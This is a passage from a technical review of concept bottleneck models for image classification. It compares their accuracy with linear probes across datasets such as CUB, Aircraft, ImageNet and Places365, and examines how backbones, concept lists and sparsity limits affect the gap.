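The concept layer discards the same share of the separation in both cases, but the bird-trained backbone has much more separation than it needs. Real bird-trained networks still misclassify 17 to 23 percent of CUB's test images. They probably place many of these birds firmly in the wrong cluster, so both models get them wrong and the errors don't affect the gap.

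Tables that mix the two kinds of backbone are easy to misread. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) lists Label-free CBM at 74.6 percent on CUB and that model's own baseline at 76.7 percent, a gap of 2.1 points. The same table lists a classifier on CLIP ViT-B/16 features at 81.9 percent, and comparing Label-free CBM with that classifier would inflate the gap to 7.3 points. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) quotes accuracies of both 75.8 and 68.0 percent for VLG-CBM on CUB, probably because the two figures come from different backbones.

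Class names can also be used as concepts. Panousis and colleagues used the 200 species names as their upper level of concepts, and their models came within 1.6 to 3.0 points of the ViT-B/16 classifier. A lower level scored CUB's 312 attributes on small patches of the image. This level was 8.7 points behind the classifier when the species names helped determine which attributes were used. An earlier method that used the same attributes without help from the species names was 22.3 points behind. Cutting the image into patches accounts for much of this loss, since a classifier on raw patch features reached only 47.8 percent. The concept "scarlet tanager" doesn't explain why a bird is a scarlet tanager, so the small gap with species names is little evidence of how large the gap would be with descriptive concepts.

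### Four kinds of fine distinction on the same features

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on general features, testing nine CBMs and a linear probe on eleven datasets with two CLIP backbones. Every method used the same training images. Their own model is PS-CBM. The table shows five of the nine methods and the median gap across all nine. In each cell, the first figure is for ResNet-50 and the second for ViT-L/14.

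| Dataset | Probe accuracy (%) | Label-free CBM | DCBM | LaBo | DN-CBM | PS-CBM | Median of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 67.4 / 84.5 | 8.8 / 7.1 | 7.6 / 3.7 | 0.6 / 2.5 | 0.8 / 1.2 | −2.7 / −0.8 | 1.8 / 3.7 |
| Aircraft | 42.5 / 62.9 | 6.3 / 9.7 | 6.1 / 5.0 | 2.2 / 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.0 | −4.5 / −2.2 | 4.0 / 5.0 |
| Food-101 | 82.7 / 93.2 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 1.0 | −0.3 / 0.2 | 1.5 / 1.0 |
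| Flowers-102 | 97.4 / 99.4 | 3.0 / 1.3 | 3.4 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.8 / −0.1 | −0.5 / −0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8 / 87.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 7.5 / 1.9 | 1.7 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 0.8 | −2.3 / −0.2 | 1.5 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5 / 98.1 | 1.2 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 | −1.3 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 |

Aircraft, Food-101, Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100 all have between 100 and 102 classes, yet their median gaps on ViT-L/14 range from 0.2 to 5.0 points, so class count can't explain the range. The label "fine-grained" doesn't explain it either, because CIFAR-100 has the same median gap as Food-101 on both backbones, and Flowers-102 has a smaller one.

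The probe's accuracy is a better guide to the size of the gap. On both backbones, datasets in this table with lower probe accuracy have larger median gaps, apart from the tie between CIFAR-100 and Food-101. This fits the cluster example, since CLIP's features separate the flowers almost perfectly and the aircraft variants poorly.

The pattern is less consistent across the other datasets that Zhao and colleagues tested. With ViT-L/14, the probe is slightly less accurate on skin lesions and surface textures than on birds, but the median gaps on those two datasets are about a point smaller than on CUB. This could be because the two datasets have fewer classes (7 and 47) or because the differences between bird species are subtler.

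On Flowers-102, Label-free CBM's gap is only 1.3 points, but it makes about three times as many errors as the probe. The gap amounts to about 32 of the 2,463 test images, and the probe misclassifies only about 15. On Aircraft the gap is larger, at 9.7 points, but the error ratio is only 1.26. The small gap on Flowers-102 also depends on a split with about 40 training images per class, twice the usual number. CUB had 20 and Aircraft 33.

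Here too, the gap varies more between methods than between datasets. On Aircraft with ViT-L/14, it ranges from −2.2 points for PS-CBM to 9.7 for Label-free CBM. DN-CBM loses only about a point on the birds, even though its autoencoder did not pick up parts of a bird's body. Its strongest concepts for a few sample birds included "Worcestershire", "Debian" and "Turkmenistan".

### Why some CBMs match or beat the probe

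PS-CBM shows GPT-4o four images of each class and asks for concepts, which are short descriptions of what the images have in common. It merges concepts that match almost exactly the same images. It then labels a training image with a concept only if the concept is on the list for the image's class and CLIP rates the match highly enough. The concept layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features, and a sparse final layer predicts the class.

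If both layers are linear, as the description suggests, the probe can represent anything that PS-CBM can, so PS-CBM's lead must come from better weights. PS-CBM has several advantages in finding them. GPT-4o has been exposed to examples of the classes, and the concept labels contain class information. CLIP's ViT-B/16 rates the matches even when the backbone is ResNet-50, a weaker network, which would explain why the lead on Aircraft is 4.5 points with ResNet-50 and 2.2 with ViT-L/14. Zhao and colleagues also chose several of PS-CBM's settings separately for each dataset and backbone, whereas DCBM used the same learning rate throughout.

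The baseline may also use slightly different features than the CBMs do. CLIP projects its image features into a space shared with text, and a CBM needs the projected features to compare an image with a phrase. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) points out that the probe in the LaBo paper uses the unprojected features. Zhao and colleagues cite the LaBo paper for their probe, so some of their gaps could partly reflect information lost in the projection.

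LaBo and DN-CBM have small gaps because they use thousands of concepts, which makes the result less impressive. LaBo's default is 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for CUB. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the content of such long lists matters by using CLIP ViT-B/32 to score random English words on CUB's images. The random words were as accurate as phrases from GPT-3 with 512 concepts, which is the number of features in the backbone, but far worse with 64.

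Yan and colleagues therefore looked for short lists of phrases that still classify the images well. Their method learns a small set of vectors for this task, then replaces each vector with the closest phrase from GPT-3's list.

| Number of concepts | CUB accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.7% | 34.8% |
| 16 | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| 32 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| 200 | 63.9% | 77.3% |

Going from 32 concepts to 200 adds 11 points on CIFAR-100 but less than 4 on CUB, which has twice as many classes. If too few concepts were the main problem on CUB, the longer list should have helped more. It seems more likely that CLIP's features contain little further information about the birds that extra concepts could recover.

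Accuracy depends on which concepts are used as well as how many. With 312 concepts on CUB, the method reached 65.2 percent using selected GPT-3 phrases and 52.6 percent using CUB's own human-written attributes, also scored by CLIP. Yan and colleagues plot their image-feature baseline as a curve without giving exact accuracies, so the gap can't be calculated exactly. Zhao and colleagues reran the method with five concepts per class. On CUB, it scored 1.8 points below their probe with ResNet-50 and 5.2 points below with ViT-L/14. On Aircraft, the gaps were 4.0 and 8.2 points.

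### Do cars behave like birds?

The nine-method comparison does not include Stanford Cars, so the most direct evidence comes from *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024), which compared Label-free CBM with a fine-tuned version of BLIP, a vision-language model that writes captions. The CBM used BLIP's image network as its backbone and concepts from GPT-3.

| | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
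|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BLIP | 83.5% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 77.7% | 77.9% | 44.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 5.7 points | 12.2 points | 33.4 points |
| Relative loss | 6.9% | 13.5% | 42.9% |
| Error ratio | 1.35 | 2.23 | 2.51 |

Cars fall between birds and aircraft on all three measures of loss. The number of classes can't explain this order, because cars and birds have almost the same number and aircraft have half as many. Yamaguchi and Nishida suggest that GPT-3 lacks the vocabulary to describe cars and aircraft well, but they did not test this explanation separately.

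The size of these gaps is doubtful, because Yamaguchi and Nishida do not say whether the CBM used BLIP's fine-tuned features or its original ones. A classifier they trained on BLIP's original features and captions reached 45.2 percent on aircraft and 80.5 percent on cars, only 0.8 and 2.6 points ahead of the CBM. If the CBM also used the original features, most of the gap on cars and aircraft comes from fine-tuning rather than from concepts. On birds the CBM was 9.7 points ahead of the same classifier, which would be surprising if both used the same features. There is probably also a copying error, because the CBM's 77.9 percent on cars appears again in the appendix as the accuracy of the classifier on original features.

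In another experiment, Yamaguchi and Nishida tested two versions of their own model, which writes a sentence about the image and then classifies it. In one version the classifier reads only the sentence, and in the other it also receives the image features. The difference in accuracy measures how much useful information the sentence leaves out. With three variants of LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, adding the image features raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on birds, 6 to 7 on cars and 13 to 15 on aircraft. The order is the same as in the table, but this comparison is cleaner because it is clear which features each version used.

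These results are not CBM gaps, and they can't isolate the effect of descriptive words because a sentence might name the class. The advantage for birds also requires a capable model. With BLIP's simpler captions, the text-only version reached 20 percent on birds, 28 percent on cars and 24 percent on aircraft.

Cagliyan and colleagues used a vision-language model to write five captions for each image, and dealt with the problem of names by deleting class names and broader category terms from the captions. A separate text classifier then predicted the class without seeing the image. It reached 76.9 percent on CUB, 93.7 percent on Food-101 and 84.2 percent on Flowers-102. There is no unconstrained baseline on the same backbone, so these figures don't give an accuracy gap, and they warn against direct comparisons with other CBMs. The result for birds does show that ordinary descriptions can separate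 most of the 200 species. Cagliyan and colleagues did not test cars or aircraft.

A few examples from Yamaguchi and Nishida's study suggest that the vocabulary for vehicles can describe features the vehicle doesn't have. For a photograph of a yellow-bellied flycatcher, Label-free CBM's top concepts were reasonable: olive-coloured sides, a green head and a small green body. For an ATR-42, a twin-engined airliner with retractable wheels, they were small wings near the nose, a single-engine propeller and fixed landing gear, all of them wrong. For a Hummer, they included off-road tyres, which was right, but also a Suzuki grille and the badge of a different truck.

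Concept lists written specifically for cars also have limits. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) prompts GPT-4o for concepts that pair an attribute, such as a shape or colour, with a part, as in "orange headlight". That format suits birds, whose species often differ in the colour of a particular part. But paint colour barely helps identify a car's model, and Stanford Cars has separate classes for the 2007 and 2012 versions of the same Audi saloon. A phrase could describe how the grille changed between those years, but a language model would have to generate that description and CLIP would have to recognise the change in images.

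Even for birds, a model may not reliably detect well-chosen concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested six concepts, including "striped breast" and "brown crown", on two species of sparrow. A classifier given the true concept labels classified all 59 test birds correctly. That score is not very impressive, because each concept was present in 29 or 30 of the birds, as it would be if it belonged to just one of the species. A model that detected the concepts from CLIP features found 97 percent of the striped breasts, but only 54 percent of its detections were correct. It found 30 percent of the brown crowns, and half of those detections were correct.

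CUB's attributes are hard to predict without labels for them. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) measured concept accuracy on the dataset's 312 attributes with CLIP ViT-B/32. A CBM trained on the attribute labels reached 71.6 percent, while CDM, which relies on CLIP's match between image and text, reached 45.6 percent. So although birds have a good vocabulary of attributes, general features capture it only in part, which is consistent with a gap of a few points on CUB.

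The idea that badges, years and trim levels widen the gap on cars is still conjecture. One earlier result is evidence against it, since restricting a classifier's answers to on or off reduced its accuracy less on Stanford Cars than on CUB. A direct test would be to train a linear probe and a CBM on the same frozen features of Stanford Cars, then count how many of the CBM's extra mistakes are between two versions of the same car.

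## How large is the gap on ImageNet and Places365?

On full ImageNet, several recent CBMs come within a point of an unconstrained baseline on the same backbone, and some slightly beat it. On Places365, results range from 0.8 points above the baseline to almost 14 below it. Among results with an ImageNet-trained backbone, Tapli and colleagues report the largest losses on both datasets. They compared CBMs against a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features over ten training runs.

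### A hundred kinds of object and 365 kinds of scene

CBM-Suite, a framework by Tapli and colleagues, uses two linear steps in its concept layer, where most recent CBMs use one. Between them is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and keeps the concept layer and the final layer from merging into one linear classifier. The concept layer learns to reproduce scores from SAIL, a vision-language model, and a linear final layer with a penalty on its weights predicts the class.

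The plain version trains its final layer on the correct labels alone, while the distilled version also trains it to bring the CBM's class scores closer to the linear probe's. The probe scores every class, so its output for an image of one breed of hound also indicates which other breeds look similar. After training, the CBM runs without the probe, and its predictions depend only on the concept scores.

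| Dataset and probe accuracy | CBM | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Relative loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, 91.30% | plain | 82.27% | 9.0 | 9.9% | 2.04 |
| | distilled | 85.47% | 5.8 | 6.4% | 1.67 |
| Places365, 47.33% | plain | 33.64% | 13.7 | 28.9% | 1.26 |
| | distilled | 35.44% | 11.9 | 25.1% | 1.23 |

With distillation, the gap is twice as large for scenes as for objects, and the relative loss is four times as large. The error ratio is smaller for scenes, as it is with Label-free CBM.

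Distillation changes only the final layer, since the concept layer has already finished training. The accuracy it recovers must therefore come from information in the concept scores that the plain final layer did not use. This unused information accounts for at least 3.2 of the 9.0 points lost on ImageNet, but only 1.8 of the 13.7 lost on Places365, even though Tapli and colleagues gave the probe's scores twice as much weight there.

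The ReLU also lowers accuracy. On the hundred ImageNet classes, a version without it had much smaller gaps:

| Concept layer | Gap, plain | Gap, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| With ReLU | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Tapli and colleagues accept this loss because the linear version is about as accurate with meaningless concepts as with relevant ones. The size of the gap should be interpreted cautiously, because two training decisions raise it from 0.9 to 9.0 points in the table, even with the same classes, features and concept list.

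### The same hundred classes with other encoders

SAIL is an unfavourable choice. Tapli and colleagues repeated the experiment with four backbones and four vision-language models, using distillation and the ReLU throughout. The DINOv2 and Franca backbones were trained on unlabelled images, and the Perception Encoder was trained on images with captions. The table shows the gap to a probe on the same backbone.

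| Backbone | Probe accuracy | SigLIP | CLIP | FLAIR | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Franca | 94.1% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Every cell has 100 classes, yet the gap ranges from 0.4 to 5.7 points. The smallest gaps may not be real losses. With 50 ImageNet validation images per class, 0.4 points is about 21 images out of 5,000.

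The choice of vision-language model affects the gap more than the choice of backbone does. Changing the vision-language model moves the gap by 2.6 to 5.3 points on any one backbone, while changing the backbone moves it by at most 2.7 points for any one vision-language model. A better backbone raises the probe's accuracy along with the CBM's, so much of the improvement cancels out in the gap. Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the backbone matters more than the vision-language model holds for accuracy but not for the gap.

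The way the concept layer learns suggests why the vision-language model matters so much. That model represents each image and each concept as a vector, and a concept's target score for an image is essentially the dot product of the two. Even with thousands of concepts, all of an image's scores are projections of the same image vector. If that vector doesn't distinguish two classes, adding concepts won't produce target scores that do. The concept layer also has to predict these scores from the backbone's features, which may not contain everything the image vector does.

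A stronger backbone doesn't always shrink the gap in proportion to the probe's error rate. With SAIL, the gap falls from 5.7 points on ResNet-50 to 3.0 on the Perception Encoder, but the error ratio rises from 1.66 to 1.87. The probe on the Perception Encoder makes so few errors that three more per hundred images nearly double its error rate.

### Do scenes lose more than objects?

Places365 has more than three times as many classes as the ImageNet subset, which could explain its larger gap in the first table. Comparing Places365 with full ImageNet is a better test of this explanation, because full ImageNet has nearly three times as many classes as Places365. Three methods have results on both of these datasets with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Each method has results with a sparse final layer and with a dense one, which can use every concept for every class.

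One of them is SALF-CBM, which Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) designed in *Show and Tell* to show where in an image each concept appears. They make 49 copies of each training image, each with a red circle in a different position, and use CLIP to compare every copy with every concept. The similarity scores form a map for each concept, and a linear layer learns to predict these maps from the backbone's features. The model then pools each map into one score, and the final layer predicts the class from these scores.

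The table shows gaps to the ordinary baseline, which has a dense final layer.

| Method | ImageNet, sparse | Places365, sparse | ImageNet, dense | Places365, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three methods lose more accuracy on Places365 scenes than on ImageNet when the final layer is sparse, and less when it is dense. The number of classes can't explain this reversal, because each dataset has the same number of classes in both cases. Scenes also don't seem inherently harder to describe with concepts, since a dense final layer predicts them from the same concept scores with little or no loss.

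The backbone is a more likely cause. The earlier sparse baseline results suggest that a network trained for a different task spreads the relevant information over many features, so a CBM on an ImageNet-trained backbone probably needs many concepts to separate scenes.

Results with other backbones fit this explanation. When Xie and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with CLIP's ViT-B/16, their sparse model's accuracy rose by 7.4 points on Places365 and 3.9 on ImageNet. On the broad categories, it rose by 11.8 points for scenes and 3.1 for objects. The change in the gap can't be calculated because the comparison has no probe on the new backbone. Prasse and colleagues did compare DCBM with a probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14, and they found a larger gap on ImageNet than on Places365.

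CBM-Suite loses 11.9 points on scenes. An unsuitable backbone probably does not explain all of that loss, because Label-free CBM loses only 4.9 points with the same kind of backbone and a sparse final layer. The ReLU and SAIL probably account for much of the difference, as they do on the hundred ImageNet classes.

### Overlapping labels, layout and use

Scene labels also overlap. In CBM-Suite's explanations, the strongest concepts for the class "natural lake" include "a reservoir", "a wetland" and "a koi pond". Many photographs could reasonably have more than one of these labels, but only one counts as correct.

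Overlap between labels explains the probe's low accuracy better than it explains the gap, because neither model can reliably choose between two labels that fit a photograph equally well. It can widen the gap only where the backbone's features contain slight evidence for the right label and errors in the concept scores outweigh that evidence. Comparing how often the right label is among each model's top five answers would help test this. If the gap nearly disappeared by that measure, most of the CBM's extra mistakes would be confusions between close alternatives.

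A list of visible things might also miss what defines a scene, because some scenes depend on how things are arranged or what people do there. CBM-Suite's top concepts for "auto showroom" include "cars parked in the lot", which also fits a car park. Its top concepts for "palace" include "a royal residence", which describes who lives in the building, something its appearance can only suggest.

The results of Benou and Riklin Raviv are evidence against layout as the main problem. Their model pools each concept's map, so its final layer receives no separate record of where a concept appeared. With a dense final layer, it still beats the ordinary baseline on Places365 by 0.8 points. Scoring concepts at separate positions also helped scenes no more than objects. The sparse version beat Label-free CBM by 3.1 points on Places365 and 3.4 on ImageNet.

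### Are the scene concepts worse?

The concept list itself could be at fault. Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy score for judging a list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores and convert them into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀₀ with the softmax function, which gives higher scores a larger share. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

H would be 0 if one concept had all the probability, and log 100, or 4.61, if all 100 had equal shares. The quantity e<sup>H</sup> is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally strong concepts that would have the same entropy.

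With SAIL's scores, the average entropy is 3.08 on Places365 and 3.66 on the ImageNet subset, equivalent to about 22 and 39 equally strong concepts. Averaging the scores within each class before computing the entropy gives the same order (2.89 and 3.74). The concepts are therefore more selective on Places365, even though the accuracy gap is larger there. This is evidence against the concept list being the cause of the larger gap.

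It is weak evidence, though, because the difference almost disappears with other vision-language models. The last column below shows the score for Tapli and colleagues' control, a list of words from an article about Roman law.

| Vision-language model | ImageNet subset | Places365 | Places365 with Roman law words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.51 |
| CLIP | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| FLAIR | 4.55 | 4.53 | 4.53 |
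| SigLIP | 4.49 | 4.51 | 4.54 |

The score clearly separates relevant from irrelevant concepts only in SAIL's results, although Tapli and colleagues write that it does so with every model. With CLIP, the legal vocabulary is slightly more selective than the scene concepts. SAIL also has the largest accuracy gap on all four backbones, while CLIP and SigLIP have the smallest, so selective scores evidently don't guarantee accurate classification. A concept such as "a body of water" can stand out in a photograph without distinguishing a lake from a reservoir.

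The concept lists also differ in length. Tapli and colleagues used 4,751 concepts for their hundred ImageNet classes, or about 48 per class. The version of the Places365 list that Benou and Riklin Raviv used has about 2,500, or about seven per class. A longer list makes more concepts available to a penalised final layer, and the entropy score doesn't measure this advantage because it covers only 100 concepts per image.

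### All thousand ImageNet classes

With ResNet-50, the two newer methods in the earlier table lose at most one point of accuracy on full ImageNet. But the gap for Benou and Riklin Raviv's sparse model ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 points when they varied the size of the red circle and the number of positions.

Several CBMs have full-ImageNet results on CLIP's ViT-L/14, where the probe reaches 83.9 percent.

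| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| PCBM-ReD | 84.48% | −0.6 |
| V2C-CBM | 84.15% | −0.2 |
| LaBo | 83.97% | −0.1 |
| Res-CBM | 82.98% | 0.9 |
| DCBM | 77.9% | 6.0 |

PCBM-ReD, the method in *Concepts from Representations*, approximates CLIP's image vectors using concepts. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the image vectors. One language model describes images that show each pattern strongly, and another turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and rates them. A selection algorithm then adds concepts one at a time, choosing those whose text vectors together best reconstruct the image vectors.

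For a new image with vector v, the method finds a small set of concepts whose weighted sum is close to v:

v ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ.

Here cⱼ is the text vector for concept j, and the weight wⱼ is the image's score for that concept. Most of these scores are zero. The final layer uses only this sum and discards the remainder, so the model loses accuracy only if the remainder contained something useful. If a class has weights a, concept j contributes wⱼ(a · cⱼ) to the class's total, so a person can still trace the prediction to individual concepts.

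The remainder has little effect on accuracy when CLIP classifies images without a trained classifier, by comparing each image's vector with the text vector for each class name. On ImageNet, this method gives 72.90 percent accuracy with the original image vectors and 72.89 percent with the rebuilt ones. Across eleven datasets, including birds and aircraft, rebuilding never reduced accuracy by more than 0.2 points. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the probe because both versions use the same features and the same classifier.

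PCBM-ReD's lead over the trained probe is harder to interpret. The probe's figure comes from the LaBo paper and is based on CLIP's unprojected features. PCBM-ReD's final layer also starts from the text vectors for the class names, which gives it information that an ordinary probe has to learn from labelled images. Finally, PCBM-ReD chooses different concepts for each image, so its concept scores, like DN-CBM's, are not a linear function of the features.

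If the aim is to rebuild a vector, the number of concepts needed should depend mainly on how complicated the vectors are, and less on the number of classes. *Concepts from Representations* reports that accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, nearly stopped rising at 300 concepts. It also states that the required number doesn't depend on the number of classes, but an average over three datasets could hide differences between them.

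DCBM scores six points below the probe and PCBM-ReD scores slightly above it, although both are compared with the same probe figure on the same thousand classes. Class count alone therefore doesn't determine the gap. A small gap also doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that even random concept layers can come close to the baseline on other datasets.

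### Headline figures without a probe

Some of the most prominent recent results can't be converted into gaps because they lack a matched baseline. Tapli and colleagues report 81.56 percent on full ImageNet and 54.64 percent on Places365 with the Perception Encoder, but no probe on that backbone for either dataset. They list these results beside Label-free CBM's, which come from a much weaker ResNet-50, so the difference reflects both a better CBM and a better backbone. Xie and colleagues report 79.43 percent on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-B/16, also without a matched baseline in their comparison.

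The CBM's 81.56 percent could look less impressive beside the missing probe's accuracy. On the hundred ImageNet classes, the Perception Encoder's probe makes about 40 percent as many errors as ResNet-50's. If that ratio held for all thousand classes, where the ResNet-50 baseline is 76.13 percent accurate, the Perception Encoder's probe would reach about 91 percent, and the CBM's gap would be about 9 points. This is a rough estimate, since the ratio could easily change with the number of classes.

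On the 100 classes, the gap for the same pairing of the Perception Encoder and CLIP is 0.7 points. Training the missing probe would therefore give an unusually direct test of the effect of class count, with the same method, backbone and vision-language model on 100 and 1,000 classes. The 100 classes aren't especially coarse, since 19 of them are dog breeds, including the Walker hound and the English foxhound, compared with 118 of the full 1,000.

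## What happens when each class may use only a few concepts?

Many CBMs that come close to their baselines on ImageNet let each class use hundreds or thousands of concepts, far more than a person can check. Limiting each class to a few concepts makes the explanations readable but widens the accuracy gap, much more on some datasets than on others. With five concepts per class, Label-free CBM's accuracy is 4.5 points below a linear probe's on CIFAR-10 and 40 points below on CUB.

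### How the limit works

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) so that researchers could compare CBMs under the same limit. Let W<sub>F</sub> be the final layer's weight matrix, with a row for each of C classes and a column for each of k concepts. Then

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{(W<sub>F</sub>)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0},

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and 1{…} equals 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. NEC is therefore the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. Individual classes can exceed it, and in models with an NEC of 5 on CUB and Places365, a few do.

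To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train the final layer with a penalty on the size of its weights. The penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and its strength λ determines how many remain nonzero. They fit the layer at 50 values of λ, from a maximum that gives the sparsest weights down to one five-hundredth of that maximum. They then take the version whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the NEC matches the target exactly.

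Training without a limit and then showing users only the top five concepts is no substitute for training with one, because the hidden concepts evidently also affect the predictions. When Srivastava and colleagues took CBMs trained on CUB without a limit and deleted all but the five largest weights per class, 49 percent of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's changed.

Models with the same NEC can also differ greatly in how many concepts they use in total. The short-list method of Yan and colleagues has a dense final layer, so at an NEC of 5 it can use only five concepts for the whole dataset, and its accuracy on CUB drops to 3.6 percent. A model with a sparse final layer and the same NEC could use up to 1,000 different concepts for the 200 species.

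### Birds and objects with five concepts each

Srivastava and colleagues compared several CBMs built on CLIP's ResNet-50, including their own, VLG-CBM. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. LaBo has no built-in way to limit its concepts, so they fitted a sparse final layer to its concept scores.

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
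|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM, five concepts | 84.05% | 56.52% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
| Label-free CBM, average | 85.43% | 62.24% | 52.70% | 62.24% |
| VLG-CBM, five concepts | 88.55% | 65.73% | 60.38% | 59.74% |
| VLG-CBM, average | 88.63% | 66.48% | 66.03% | 62.70% |
| LaBo, five concepts | 78.69% | 44.82% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| LaBo, average | 82.05% | 55.18% | 59.27% | 45.53% |

Label-free CBM has the same average on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This could be a copying error, but both averages are plausible because Du and colleagues measured 64.6 and 66.0 percent on these datasets with nearly 30 concepts per class.

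The comparison does not include a linear probe, but Du and colleagues trained one on the same backbone. It reached 88.55 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 70.19 on CIFAR-100, 71.00 on CUB and 73.14 on ImageNet. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), the paper that introduced LaBo, gives nearly the same figures for the two CIFAR datasets. The next table shows how much accuracy is lost under the tight limit relative to the average, and the full gap to Du and colleagues' probe.

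| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the tight limit, in points** | | | | |
| Label-free CBM | 1.4 | 5.7 | 21.4 | 9.4 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| LaBo | 3.4 | 10.4 | 17.3 | 21.3 |
| **Accuracy gap with five concepts** | | | | |
| Label-free CBM | 4.5 | 13.7 | 39.7 | 20.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.0 | 4.5 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| LaBo | 9.9 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 48.9 |

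For Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, the tight limit of five concepts lowers accuracy about twice as much on 200 kinds of bird as on ImageNet's 1,000 mixed classes. Each drop is measured from an average that includes this limit, and would be a fifth larger if measured from the average of the other five limits.

The accuracy loss on birds is probably large because many species look alike. The model needs some of a sparrow's five concepts to distinguish it from gulls and hummingbirds, which leaves few to distinguish it from other sparrows. One misjudged concept is then more likely to change the answer. Fewer classes resemble a school bus, so five concepts distinguish it better.

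LaBo is the exception, because it loses more accuracy on ImageNet than on CUB. It normally makes a prediction by adding up a very large number of tiny contributions. In Srivastava and colleagues' examples from CUB, the top phrases contribute about 0.02 each and all the others together more than 41. Several phrases are also near-duplicates, such as two about goldfinches forming flocks. Five such phrases can't replace thousands, but this doesn't explain why the loss is larger on ImageNet.

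The full gap follows the number of classes more closely than the accuracy lost to the limit does. For VLG-CBM and LaBo, the full gap rises with each increase in the number of classes, from 10 to 1,000. For Label-free CBM, only the CUB result breaks this pattern. VLG-CBM's gap is larger on ImageNet than on CUB because the model is already about 10 points behind the probe on ImageNet, on average. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only four datasets and the methods share the same features.

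### What the object detector adds

VLG-CBM starts with concepts that a language model lists for each class, as Label-free CBM does, but it labels the training images using Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a text describes. In each image, the detector searches for the concepts listed for that image's class and draws a box around each match, with a confidence score. VLG-CBM discards boxes with low confidence and drops any concept that never gets a box, which removes suggestions such as "loud music". The concept layer then learns to predict which concepts have boxes in an image. Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled with that concept alone, so the layer learns to associate the concept with the right part of the picture.

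Measured against CUB's attribute labels, the concept detector found 97 percent of the attributes present, but 28 percent of its detections were wrong.

VLG-CBM's explanations consist almost entirely of things the model detects in the image. On CUB, only 0.6 percent of its top-five concepts were evidence because they were absent, compared with 23 percent for Label-free CBM. This could explain much of the difference in accuracy when each class may use only a few concepts. If 10 of 200 species have a red crest, seeing one leaves 10 candidates, while seeing none leaves 190, so a model that relies on absent features needs many of them to identify a species.

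VLG-CBM's advantage is smaller when each class may use more concepts. On ImageNet, the averages imply a mean accuracy over the five looser limits of 64.1 percent for Label-free CBM and 63.3 percent for VLG-CBM. The detector's labels seem to make a few concepts more useful on ImageNet without making a longer list more informative.

Part of VLG-CBM's advantage doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. The detector looks for a concept only in images of classes whose lists include it. If "black V on the back" is on only one species' list, only images of that species can have the label, and learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza" and found that VLG-CBM, using only one or two concepts per prediction, still came close to its unconstrained baseline on CUB.

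They then ran the detector for every concept on every image. With about five concepts per prediction, this version reached 69.1 percent on CUB, compared with 58.1 percent for Label-free CBM and 76.7 percent for the baseline. The detector-based model still leads Label-free CBM by 11 points without the shortcut, but meaningful concepts again did only slightly better than random words. VLG-CBM's small accuracy loss under tight limits is therefore weak evidence that well-chosen concepts overcome the difficulty of fine distinctions.

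### Concept quality and class count

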